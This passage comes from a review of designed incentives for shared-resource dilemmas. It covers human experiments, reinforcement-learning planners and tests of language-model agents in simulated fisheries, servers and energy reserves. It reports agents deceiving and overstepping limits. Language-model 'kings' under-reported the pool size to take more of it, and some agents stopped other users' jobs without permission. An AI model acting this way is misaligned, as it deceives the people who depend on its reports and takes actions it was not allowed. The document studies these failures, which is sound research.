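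The method assumes that users settle into the new equilibrium after every change in the charge. If they were still adjusting, the planner would underestimate their response. For example, if it saw each user's take fall only to 19.5 after the test charge of 6, it would conclude that it needed a charge of 96, which would eventually reduce each user's take to 4 units. The group would then earn 2,000 from the resource, the same as in the original tragedy, until the planner corrected its mistake through further tests.

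## Do designed incentives work on people and on AI agents?

The guarantees for the steering methods in the previous section depend on assumptions about how users learn, and a designer can't inspect a person's learning rule. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, avoided the problem by recording how people play a commons game, training neural networks to imitate them, and letting a planner practise on the imitations. The planner learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to a higher score, in this case the players' total earnings. They then tested the planner on new players.

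### A planner that allocates a common pool

Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the planner offers each player some of the pool, or nothing, and the players decide how much of it to return. They earn whatever they keep. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't exceed 200. If the planner hands out a full pool, the players must return 143 units to refill it and can keep the other 57.

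This planner changes payoffs indirectly, through its rule for dividing the pool. It adds no rewards or fines, so it works more like a manager who sets fishing quotas. The rule determines what a player gains later by returning a unit now. A returned unit grows to 1.4. Under an equal split, the player gets back a quarter of that, 0.35. If the split is proportional to what each player last returned, the player gets back the whole 1.4, as if everyone had a private account.

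Koster and colleagues compared the learned planner with both of these rules and an even mixture of them. Each rule governed 40 groups of four people for 40 rounds. The second column of the table follows from the rules and applies while the pool is below its maximum.

| Rule | Next-round return on one extra unit | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|
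| Equal | 0.35 | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 0.875 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 1.4 | 60% | None |
| Learned planner | Varies | 65% | About 36% |

Under the equal rule, nearly every group exhausted the pool. The proportional rule gave players a good reason to return what they received, but a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return from then on. Often a single player ended up with the entire pool.

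Players earned about 150% more under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, the best fixed rule. They also shared the earnings more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The planner had a smaller advantage in keeping everyone in the game, since the mixed rule did that in 30% of games.

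### A simple copy of the learned rule

The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was nearly full. It stopped making offers to players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare these short exclusions to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection.

Being strict when the resource is scarce reverses the timing that Cao and colleagues recommended for fines. In this game, however, leniency does little harm when the pool is full, because anything the players return beyond 143 units is wasted.

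Koster and colleagues turned these observations into a formula. The manager divides a share w of the pool equally, and divides the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, where

w = (pool/200)²².

They chose the exponent by trying many values on the simulated players. With 22, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is close to full:

| Pool | Share divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
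|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | Less than 0.1 |

Players could return only whole units, so an excluded player could not start contributing again until the pool reached about 170. In simulations, readmitting players earlier worked badly because they were offered too little to take part.

In a second experiment, people earned more under both the formula and the learned planner than under the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ significantly between the formula and the planner, but they were most equal under the formula. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on the new data and ran a third experiment with 80 groups under each rule. People earned more under the retrained planner than under the formula, but their earnings were again less equal.

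Players found the formula fairer and easier to understand than the planner, and would rather have played again under the formula. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the planner, though, because players under the formula read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A designer who uses a neural network may not be able to give a better explanation, because even the network's developers can't easily explain its decisions.

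The effect also lasted in a fourth experiment, where groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule. Changing only how a choice is presented seems to have a less lasting effect. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people in a commons game a default level of extraction. A low default reduced extraction at first, but people soon took as much as those who had no default. A high default increased extraction, and the increase took longer to fade.

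The evidence from Koster and colleagues is strong for the game they studied, but players in that game can keep no more than the planner gives them, and most designers lack that power. The manager of an open fishery, for example, would first have to stop boats from exceeding their quotas. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and they played for small bonuses over less than an hour.

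### Overlapping pools on a network

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extend the idea to users who draw on several local pools, but test it only in simulation. Each of the 50 users is at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Cooperators put resources into every pool they belong to, the contents grow by half up to a limit, and a planner divides each pool among its members. Users copy one another by the Fermi rule, and those with too few resources can't contribute even if their strategy is to cooperate.

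The fixed rules failed much as they did with people. Equal division reduced cooperation to almost zero. Proportional division kept it at about 50% but trapped the other users in poverty, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner achieved nearly full cooperation and a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 over 200 steps on scale-free networks, where a few users have very many neighbours.

When that planner learned by trial and error alone, none of eight training runs reached 90% cooperation, and none did when it first imitated the equal and proportional rules. Seven of eight did when it also imitated a rule like the formula from Koster and colleagues. This suggests that the planner could improve on a good rule but would struggle to find one on its own.

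The learned planner was also unreliable on networks it had not seen in training. Its performance declined over 20,000 steps on two of the four types. A simpler rule derived from its behaviour did better on all four. This rule mixes equal division, proportional division and leaving resources with the user at the centre of the pool, depending on how rich the neighbourhood is and how many neighbours the central user has. Poorly connected users keep more of their own pools, while hubs share theirs more equally once the neighbourhood is rich. A manager could therefore use reinforcement learning to find a good rule, then apply a version simple enough to check and explain.

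### Planners that change payoffs

An earlier method uses a designer more like the one in the previous sections. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) describe an incentive designer that adds a reward or charge to each user's payoff, such as a road toll that varies by time of day. The designer tests a set of incentives on simulated users, who learn until they reach a Nash equilibrium. It then scores the result, subtracts a cost for the incentives, and uses the scores so far to choose which incentives to try next.

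The method applies to potential games, in which a single function rises whenever a user makes a change that benefits itself. The five-user commons is one of these games, and its function is

KX − Σxᵢ² − Σxᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum counts each pair of users once. With K = 120, the function peaks when each user takes 20 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. A tax of τ per unit subtracts τX from the function, and at τ = 48 the peak moves to 12 units each, the social optimum. A designer can therefore predict how users will respond to a tax by finding the peak of one function, however many users there are. Mguni and colleagues applied their method to a logistics problem with 2,000 simulated agents and to traffic in part of London.

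These methods assume that the designer knows what users want or can estimate it well. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, drop this assumption. Their users have different hidden traits, such as skill or preferences, that affect how they respond to the planner's decisions. One part of the system uses complete records of past behaviour to infer traits that help predict what happened next. A second part learns to make the same inferences while users are still acting. The planner then does much of its training in a simulation based on these inferences, so it needs fewer experiments on the real system.

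The planner achieved more total welfare from less data than standard reinforcement learning methods in three simulated tasks: setting taxes, coordinating a team and choosing where to build a facility. Only the tax task clearly involves changing payoffs, and none of the tasks is a commons. The method could suit a commons whose users differ widely, such as a fishery with both small boats and trawlers. But neither this study nor the one by Mguni and colleagues tested its incentives on people, so the results may not hold if real users behave differently from the simulated ones.

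### Language-model agents in a shared fishery

An AI agent built on a language model chooses what to do based on a description of its situation. Unlike the simulated users in earlier sections, it doesn't need a specified learning rule or selection intensity. Researchers often test groups of these agents in GovSim, a set of simulated commons that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024.

In the GovSim fishery, agents decide each round how many fish to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. Five agents who share a lake of 100 fish can catch 10 each every round forever, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each tries to catch 12, the lake falls to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and they empty it in the third. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Draining the Energy Commons* that most groups in the 2024 tests failed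 to preserve the resource.

Newer models do better, at least when fish are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version in which each of five agents needs 7 fish per round and leaves the game permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Without any laws, 72.5% of groups kept the abundant fishery going for all 12 rounds, though some of these groups lost members.

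Rehm then let the agents govern themselves. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limited catches, imposed penalties, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and laws that passed applied automatically in every later round. Eight models played five games in each condition. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

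| Fishery | Most the lake can replace per round | Catch that five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised the survival rate in the abundant fishery by 22.5 percentage points. In matched pairs of games, 12 groups survived only with laws and 3 survived only without them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

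In the fatal fishery, the lake can feed only four agents. A group could survive if it expelled one member early enough, and the agents often proposed this but almost never agreed to it. Proposals passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview shown to voters named the member to be expelled. Rehm replayed the vote on one fixed law under different conditions. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named a member who would leave at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

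A shared fund made expulsion largely unnecessary. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, survival in the fatal fishery rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. At the lake's final capacity, the group falls 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for 14 rounds. Most groups still failed, partly because the fund paid out only if the agents passed a law to distribute it. Letting one agent enact laws unilaterally raised survival to only 15%, and it risks creating a ruler who takes the resource.

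Many of these laws change payoffs, but the users write them, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would respond to an outside designer. A designer with its own funds could pay users without waiting for a vote. These payments would keep users alive, but wouldn't by themselves give anyone a reason to catch less.

### Overdrawing a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of the same model act as households that had spare electricity by day and needed it at night. Each was instructed to keep its own supply running, and could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, reduce its own use or draw on the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The reserve replenished itself like the Gordon–Schaefer fish stock, fastest when half full.

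The experimenters kept demand the same and varied how fast the reserve recovered. Models from three companies all preserved the reserve when demand didn't exceed the maximum it could replenish per round. When demand was 10% or 20% above that maximum, all three overdrew the reserve. At 20%, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum replenishment, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents then had less energy for the rest of the game.

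Even selfish users could have avoided the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that households would have preserved the reserve if each had maximized its own long-run service and valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved more like users who care much less about the future.

A threat to cut an agent's share many rounds later may do little if the agent gives the future so little weight. A charge on each withdrawal should work better because it takes effect immediately, but the experiment included no designer who could impose one.

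### Telling agents to use less

The simplest intervention is to change an agent's instructions, and this can help a great deal. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting agents in GovSim. In the first, each agent was told to predict what the others would do and respond. In the second, each was told to work out from the situation and its assigned role how the group should divide the resource, and then take its share. The second raised the group's total gain from 207 to 400 with no change in payoffs.

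In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a limit to what instructions can do. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each requests between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests total 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If the total X is higher, the server multiplies every request by (20/X)². Each agent therefore gets 4 units if all five request 4, but only 2 if all five request 8.

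Some agents had instructions to prioritize the quality of their own work over avoiding server overload. Others had the reverse priority, or had both goals without a ranking. Both alternatives reduced the overload, but neither ended it. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back, even though they received a report on the overload after each round.

The server's rule explains why. If the server is overloaded and the other four agents request a total of t, an agent that requests x gets 400x/(x + t)², which increases with x as long as x is less than t. Since t is always at least 8 and no agent can request more than 8, requesting the maximum always gets an agent the most computing power. The penalty for overload falls on everyone, as with Park and van der Schaar's intervention device, but here it is too weak to make restraint worthwhile.

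A designer could fix this by strengthening the rule. If the server multiplied requests by (20/X)⁶, an agent whose four colleagues each requested 4 would do best to request 4 as well, because requesting 5 would get it only 3.7. Huang and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the rule, so their experiment doesn't show whether language-model agents would respond to the stronger penalty. They conclude that such systems may need hard limits or better coordination mechanisms.

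Even instructions that work may not last, because users choose what to tell their agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, including a commons, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs, according to the Fermi rule. In larger groups, selfish strategies became dominant and total payoffs were low by the end.

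The arithmetic of the commons game suggests why group size matters. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. In a group of four, one defector reduces the next round's stock by about 16%, which hurts the defector too, but in a group of 64 the reduction is only 0.8%. Much like any other cooperative strategy, a cooperative prompt therefore disappears if users who drop it earn more, unless somebody changes the payoffs.

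### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Instead of giving separate agents better incentives, a designer can let one agent act for all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two arrangements. In one of its settings, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small to run all their AI jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over 25 scenarios.

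| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents who can communicate | Separate agents who can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Besides the overuse, many agents did nothing at all. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent money on jobs they never finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per game, while Opus 5 agents never did.

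Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. Leaders told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single coordinator when there were four or eight users. Like a system designer, such a leader stands apart from the users and tries to improve the overall result. But the leaders gave directions, and in some versions controlled the tools, and never changed the users' payoffs.

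Instructions alone were enough in another setting, a fully booked clinic where urgent patients need appointments. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved a good outcome for 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator. The separate agents often offered patients a later date or another alternative. When Paliskara and colleagues instructed them to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from any caller and complete the booking before ending the call, they achieved a good outcome for 95.3% of urgent patients.

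Instructions may have worked better here than on the shared server because following them helped the agent's own patient. On the server, an agent that requests less computing power gives something up to benefit others. If this explanation is right, a designer should first check whether users gain by ignoring an instruction, and consider changing payoffs only if they do.

### Capacity that nobody uses

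Groups of agents can also use too little of a resource. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents send jobs to two servers. Server A has recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still shows it as unavailable. At the final decision, nine jobs remain. Server A can complete six and server B two, so the group can complete eight if enough agents choose each server.

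Before that decision, the experimenters showed the agents a record of a successful request to server A. Four of the five models then sent all or nearly all of their requests there. They completed about six jobs and left server B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to server B and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen server A with 74% probability, the group would have completed an average of 7.4 jobs.

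This failure happens because agents with the same model and the same information tend to make the same choice, even when that goes against their self-interest. When the other eight agents choose server A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of getting its job done there but would be certain to get it done on server B. *Theory of Scene* proves that if two agents choose independently between two options, with the same probabilities, they have at most a 50% chance of picking different ones.

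Ezaki and colleagues found that adding a number to each agent's prompt, with no explanation of what it was for, helped some models. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the final round.

| Model | No number | Same number for everyone | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
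| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol mostly treated high numbers as a reason to choose server B, so different numbers spread its requests across the two servers. Haiku had ignored the numbers, but it did better when a rule told every agent which server to use for each range of numbers, completing 7.46 jobs on average. For Luna, this rule worked no better than a partial one, which sent agents with low numbers to server B and let the rest choose. In another test, the partial rule lowered Luna's average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25.

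These experiments changed information and rules but not payoffs. Still, they suggest a problem for a designer who sets prices. In a version without a server failure, all 16 agents built on Luna first chose server A. Ten failed to get a place, saw that server B had been idle, and all switched to it. The eight that were still waiting then all went back to server A. Raising the price of server A could also make agents switch together if they all saw the same price and reacted the same way. The designer might do better to offer different agents different prices, or to sell a fixed number of places on each server.

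## When does a designer's interference fail or do harm?

Interference can fail because some learning users can outlast any budget, as shown earlier, but it can also fail for reasons unrelated to how users learn. In most of the previous sections, the designer had a sensible goal, no stake in the resource, and authority over every user, and the users had no enforcement of their own. Real designers often lack one or more of these advantages.

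### More cooperation but lower welfare

Most cost calculations in this literature are meant to find the cheapest incentive that reaches a target level of cooperation. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) instead look for the incentive that gives the highest social welfare, which is the users' total payoff minus what the designer spends. They use the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and 50 users who copy one another and occasionally try a strategy at random.

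Each cooperator in this game adds 1 to the total payoff. A reward that reaches the cooperator in full doesn't change the total, because the cooperator gains what the designer loses. But suppose only 70% of the designer's spending reaches cooperators. To give a cooperator 1.2, the designer has to spend 1.71, so the cooperator's net contribution falls from 1 to 0.49. With a reward of 2 it falls to 0.14, and above 2.33 it is negative.

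Welfare in this case peaks at roughly 0.24 per user, with a reward of about 1.2 and only about half of the users cooperating. A reward of 2 would bring nearly everyone to cooperate, but even with full cooperation, welfare would be only 0.14 per user.

Punishment has a similar optimum. When the designer can take 3 from a defector for each 1 it spends, Han and colleagues find that welfare peaks at a punishment of about 1.6, with about 80% of users cooperating. Harsher punishment produces more cooperation but lowers welfare, because some users always experiment with defection and each of them loses more.

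At equal efficiency, rewards led to positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions than punishments did. This is compatible with the earlier finding that punishment is the cheaper way to maintain cooperation, because that finding concerns the designer's spending and this one concerns welfare. The welfare result also depends on an assumption about fines. A punishment of 1 that costs the designer 1 counts as a loss of 2, since the defector's loss benefits nobody. That is right for a prison sentence or a wrecked boat, but a monetary fine goes to the designer. If the model counted fines as revenue, only the cost of enforcement would be lost, and much of the case for rewards over punishments would disappear.

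The same difference arises when users reward or punish one another. A user who pays 1 to take 3 from a defector lowers the total payoff by 4, while one who pays 1 to give 3 to a cooperator raises it by 2. In most of the simulations by Han and colleagues, peer punishment produced more cooperation than peer reward but less welfare. Making punishment more powerful usually lowered welfare.

Two later papers compare the best reward for welfare with the cheapest one. One of them, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulates users on a grid, where the designer rewards cooperators who have few cooperating neighbours. Among rewards that brought cooperation above 90%, a reward of about 2.6 cost the designer least, but a reward of 3.0 produced the highest welfare. Rewards in this test were pure transfers, so the extra spending was not a loss to the group. The larger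 reward probably raised welfare by spreading cooperation sooner.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* proves a more general result for rewards that lose some of their value before reaching users. The best reward is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the defectors' advantage. When it isn't zero, it gets closer to that amount as users respond more strongly to payoffs. For 100 users with the standard payoffs, the designer would spend about 1.28 per cooperator if 80% of the reward's value reached them. The best punishment was often zero. The researchers found a nonzero example only by assuming that cooperating gives the other player 25 times what the cooperator gives up.

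This theorem is weaker support for moderate incentives than it appears, because its welfare measure covers only periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors. Suppose that 100 users respond very strongly to payoffs and rewards are pure transfers. By the paper's formulas, raising the reward from 1.02 to anything larger cuts welfare from about 51,800 to 30,900. The total falls only because the mixed period ends sooner. Everyone then cooperates and earns more, but the measure leaves out those later earnings. Han and colleagues average over all states of the population, including full cooperation, so their evidence is sounder.

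None of these models includes a resource stock. In some of the earlier examples, 83% of users had to cooperate to sustain the resource, so a designer who aimed for 50% cooperation because it maximised current payoffs would lose the resource. A designer should maximise welfare rather than cooperation, but the welfare calculation has to include the resource's value in later years.

### A designer that takes from the pool

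A designer with a stake in the resource may use its position to take more of it. James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker studied this in *Bosses and Kings* (2011), an experiment with 280 people in 70 groups of four. Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises the experiment and repeats it with language models.

In the commons version, each group shared a pool of $120. Players could take up to $30 each in steps of $3. They kept a third of what they took, and the group split the rest of the pool equally. Taking $3 therefore earned a player 25 cents and cost each of the other three 75 cents. Everyone earned $30 if nobody took anything, but only $10 if everyone took $30.

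Nine groups played with equal powers. In eight groups, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the three others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In 19 groups, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained. The other 34 groups played versions with the same payoffs, but the money started in private accounts and players decided how much to contribute.

The kings in the commons version took an average of $18.16. The other players, called peasants, had each left about $13.41 of the $30 they were allowed to take. Borah describes $13.41 as the whole remaining pool, but it must be the amount per peasant, because at least $30 always remains under the rules. The pool would then have held about $70 when the king chose, and the average king took roughly a quarter of it.

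When the money started in private accounts, kings took an average of only $0.63. A purely selfish king would have taken everything in both versions, so people seem more willing to take from a common pool than from money that others contributed. A designer may therefore behave better if the resource, or the fund that pays for incentives, visibly belongs to the users.

Borah turned the one-round game into a 12-round game for four copies of the same language model. Whatever remained in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, so a group could take $60 per round indefinitely. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In another version, the king also announced the size of the pool, and the peasants saw only that announcement. The table shows how many of five games lasted all 12 rounds.

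| Model | Equal powers | Boss | King | King who announces the pool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, and five of the six models mostly reported less than it held. This encouraged peasants to take less and left more for the king. The role names don't seem to explain the kings' behaviour, because the results hardly changed when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models.

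Most of these kings also harmed themselves. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns $25 and the game ends. A king who takes $15 earns $20, the pool refills, and the king can earn $20 every round, for a total of $240. Even a purely selfish king should therefore protect the pool until the last round. GPT-4o-mini's kings emptied the pool almost at once, even though the model answered every question correctly in a separate test of sustainable extraction. The human kings played only one round, so they had no future earnings to protect.

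The six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Borah also tested Gemini-3.1-Flash, which preserved the pool in all five games with a king. The king took an average of 15% of what the peasants left.

Unlike the designers in earlier sections, a king takes from the resource directly and doesn't change anyone's incentives. A self-interested designer who could tax would have less reason to ruin the resource. In the five-user commons, a designer who kept the revenue would earn the most by charging 60 per unit instead of 48. This would preserve the resource but leave each user with 100, compared with 400 without a designer.

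The experiments suggest some safeguards. Limiting how much the last player could take raised the number of language-model games that survived from 7 to 14. Measuring the resource independently would make false reports harder. The most direct protection is to give the designer no share of the resource, as Han and Tran-Thanh assume when they place their decision-maker outside the population. However, someone then has to fund the designer and check its work.

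### Users outside the designer's reach

Fish, rivers and air pollution cross borders, but a government can change the incentives of its own fleet and not those of its neighbours. *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (Paarporn and Nelson, 2024) extends the feedback equations to this case. One population has incentives that would sustain the resource if it were the only user. In the other, defection always has the higher payoff, so all its members end up defecting.

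Let θ and α again be the rates at which cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it in the responsible population, and let α₂ be the rate at which the outsiders deplete it. The resource holds steady when restoration equals total depletion:

θx = α(1 − x) + α₂, which gives x = (α + α₂)/(α + θ).

As the outsiders take more, a larger share x of the responsible population has to cooperate. If α₂ exceeds θ, the resource collapses even with full cooperation.

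The resource can also collapse well before that point. The outcome depends on whether the incentives in the responsible population are strong enough to produce the extra cooperation. In the steady example from the second section, θ = 2, α = 1, and a user on a depleted resource gains R₀ − T₀ = 1.5 by cooperating with another cooperator. The table compares this example with a version in which the user loses 0.5 instead and everything else is the same. The resource levels follow from Paarporn and Nelson's equations.

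| Outsiders' depletion rate α₂ | Responsible users who must cooperate | Resource level, R₀ − T₀ = 1.5 | Resource level, R₀ − T₀ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 36% | Exhausted |
| 1.5 | 83% | 35% | Exhausted |
| Above 2 | More than 100% | Exhausted | Exhausted |

With the weaker incentives, the resource collapses once the outsiders' take, α₂, reaches about 0.97, less than half of what the responsible population could restore if everyone cooperated. With the stronger incentives, the resource survives until α₂ reaches 2, but there is little warning before it collapses. Its level drops only from 40% to 33% as α₂ rises to 2, and any further increase destroys the resource.

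A designer's success in its own territory can therefore benefit mainly the outsiders. Paarporn and Nelson suppose that the outsiders' government chooses α₂ to maximise α₂ multiplied by the resource level. Under the stronger incentives, its best choice is α₂ = 2. Everyone in the responsible population then has to hold back, and the outsiders take everything that this restraint restores. Under the weaker incentives, its best choice is about 0.47, because the resource declines faster as the outsiders take more.

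In an earlier section, a designer with a depleted resource had to focus on S₀, the payoff from holding back when others don't. But Paarporn and Nelson find that when outsiders exploit the resource as profitably as they can, a bonus for mutual cooperation, R₀, raises the resource level far more than a bonus to S₀. Under this pressure, most of the designer's own users must already be cooperating, so they mostly meet other cooperators and seldom collect a bonus for cooperating alone. With the stronger incentives and α₂ = 2, raising R₀ − T₀ from 1.5 to 2 would raise the resource level from 33% to 40%, but it would also increase the outsiders' gain by a fifth, at the responsible population's expense.

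Vahmian and Paarporn replace the single outside government with several, each of which sets the depletion rate for its own population. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, where all of them choose the same rate, the number of governments matters only under the weaker incentives:

| Greedy governments | Resource level, R₀ − T₀ = 1.5 | Resource level, R₀ − T₀ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
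| 10 | 33% | 2% |

In general, if R₀ exceeds T₀ in the responsible population, the resource survives any number of greedy governments. Otherwise, its level approaches zero as their number grows. Each government's own gain shrinks towards zero in both cases.

The reassuring column relies on the favourable assumptions that the governments see one another's choices and stop exactly at the edge of collapse. Several resource levels are possible at that edge, and Vahmian and Paarporn assign the highest. A small miscalculation would destroy the resource. Vahmian and Paarporn also show that the game has infinitely many other equilibria, in which the resource is gone. In these, the governments take so much that no single one could save the resource by holding back, so none has a reason to change.

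The best remedy is to extend the designer's authority, for example through a treaty that covers every fleet. If that isn't possible, a designer can use incentives that affect everyone who uses the resource, such as a landing fee at the only port or Park and van der Schaar's device, which slows a network for all its users.

### Outside rules and the users' own restraint

Even a well-meaning designer with full authority can do harm if users are already restraining one another. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that have managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without private ownership or state control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. In Alanya,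 in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing sites and moved along the coast each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Crews who found someone else at their site had a strong reason to object, so the rule needed almost no paid enforcement.

Ostrom compared these cases with others that had failed. The successful communities usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions and a say for users in changing them. They also had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside governments at least accepted their right to organise. Case studies like these can't prove that the rules caused the success, since cooperative communities may also be better at writing rules. But they show that people who share a resource don't always overuse it as Hardin's herdsmen do.

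Laboratory experiments support part of the explanation. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Roy Gardner found that groups in a commons game did much better if they could talk. Groups that could also agree on their own penalties came close to the best possible result. Penalties without discussion helped much less, because people spent much of what they gained punishing one another.

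Field experiments have found that a weak rule from outside can undermine this kind of restraint. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had villagers in rural Colombia play a game about gathering firewood from a shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds, while others faced an outside limit on gathering, with a small chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. Standard theory predicted that the limit would help, and people did take less at first. But their choices became more selfish over time, and they ended up worse off than the groups that could talk. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis concluded that outside control had crowded out concern for the group.

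*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A plausible explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and came to see lateness as something they could buy.

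Both experiments tested weak penalties, so they don't show that outside rules fail in general. A fine large enough to outweigh the gain from overuse could still work even if it destroyed all goodwill. But the experiments do suggest that a designer who lacks the means to enforce a rule properly may do better to leave users alone or help them organise. The day-care result is also a reason not to assume that a designer can try a fine and then undo it without harm.

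### Paying the enforcers

An incentive can displace users' own enforcement even if it doesn't change their motives. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population with defectors and three kinds of cooperator. Plain cooperators only cooperate, social punishers also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, and social rewarders also give up some of theirs to reward cooperators. An outside institution can reward or punish any of these types.

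On a grid of 10,000 users, rewarding plain cooperators worked no better than having no institution, and in some runs it sped up the decline of cooperation. Rewarding the punishers, or both kinds of enforcer, worked best. Also rewarding plain cooperators did not improve the results.

In these simulations, a cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and a defector earns 5. If punishers take 3 from a defector, it earns 2 from them, so defecting against them earns less than cooperating. But plain cooperators benefit from this protection without giving up any of their own payoff to punish. If the institution gives plain cooperators a reward of 1 and punishers nothing, users have even more reason to stop punishing. Once the punishers have gone, a rewarded cooperator earns 4 from another cooperator while a defector earns 5, and defection spreads. The same reward would have been large enough if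 it had gone to the punishers, who would then earn 4 while defectors earned 2.

Rewarding punishers can't sustain cooperation if the punishment is too weak. When punishers gave up 0.6 in payoff to take only 0.4 or 1 from a defector, cooperation died out under every reward policy that Nguyen and colleagues tested. When the punishment took 3, cooperation lasted under several policies that rewarded punishers.

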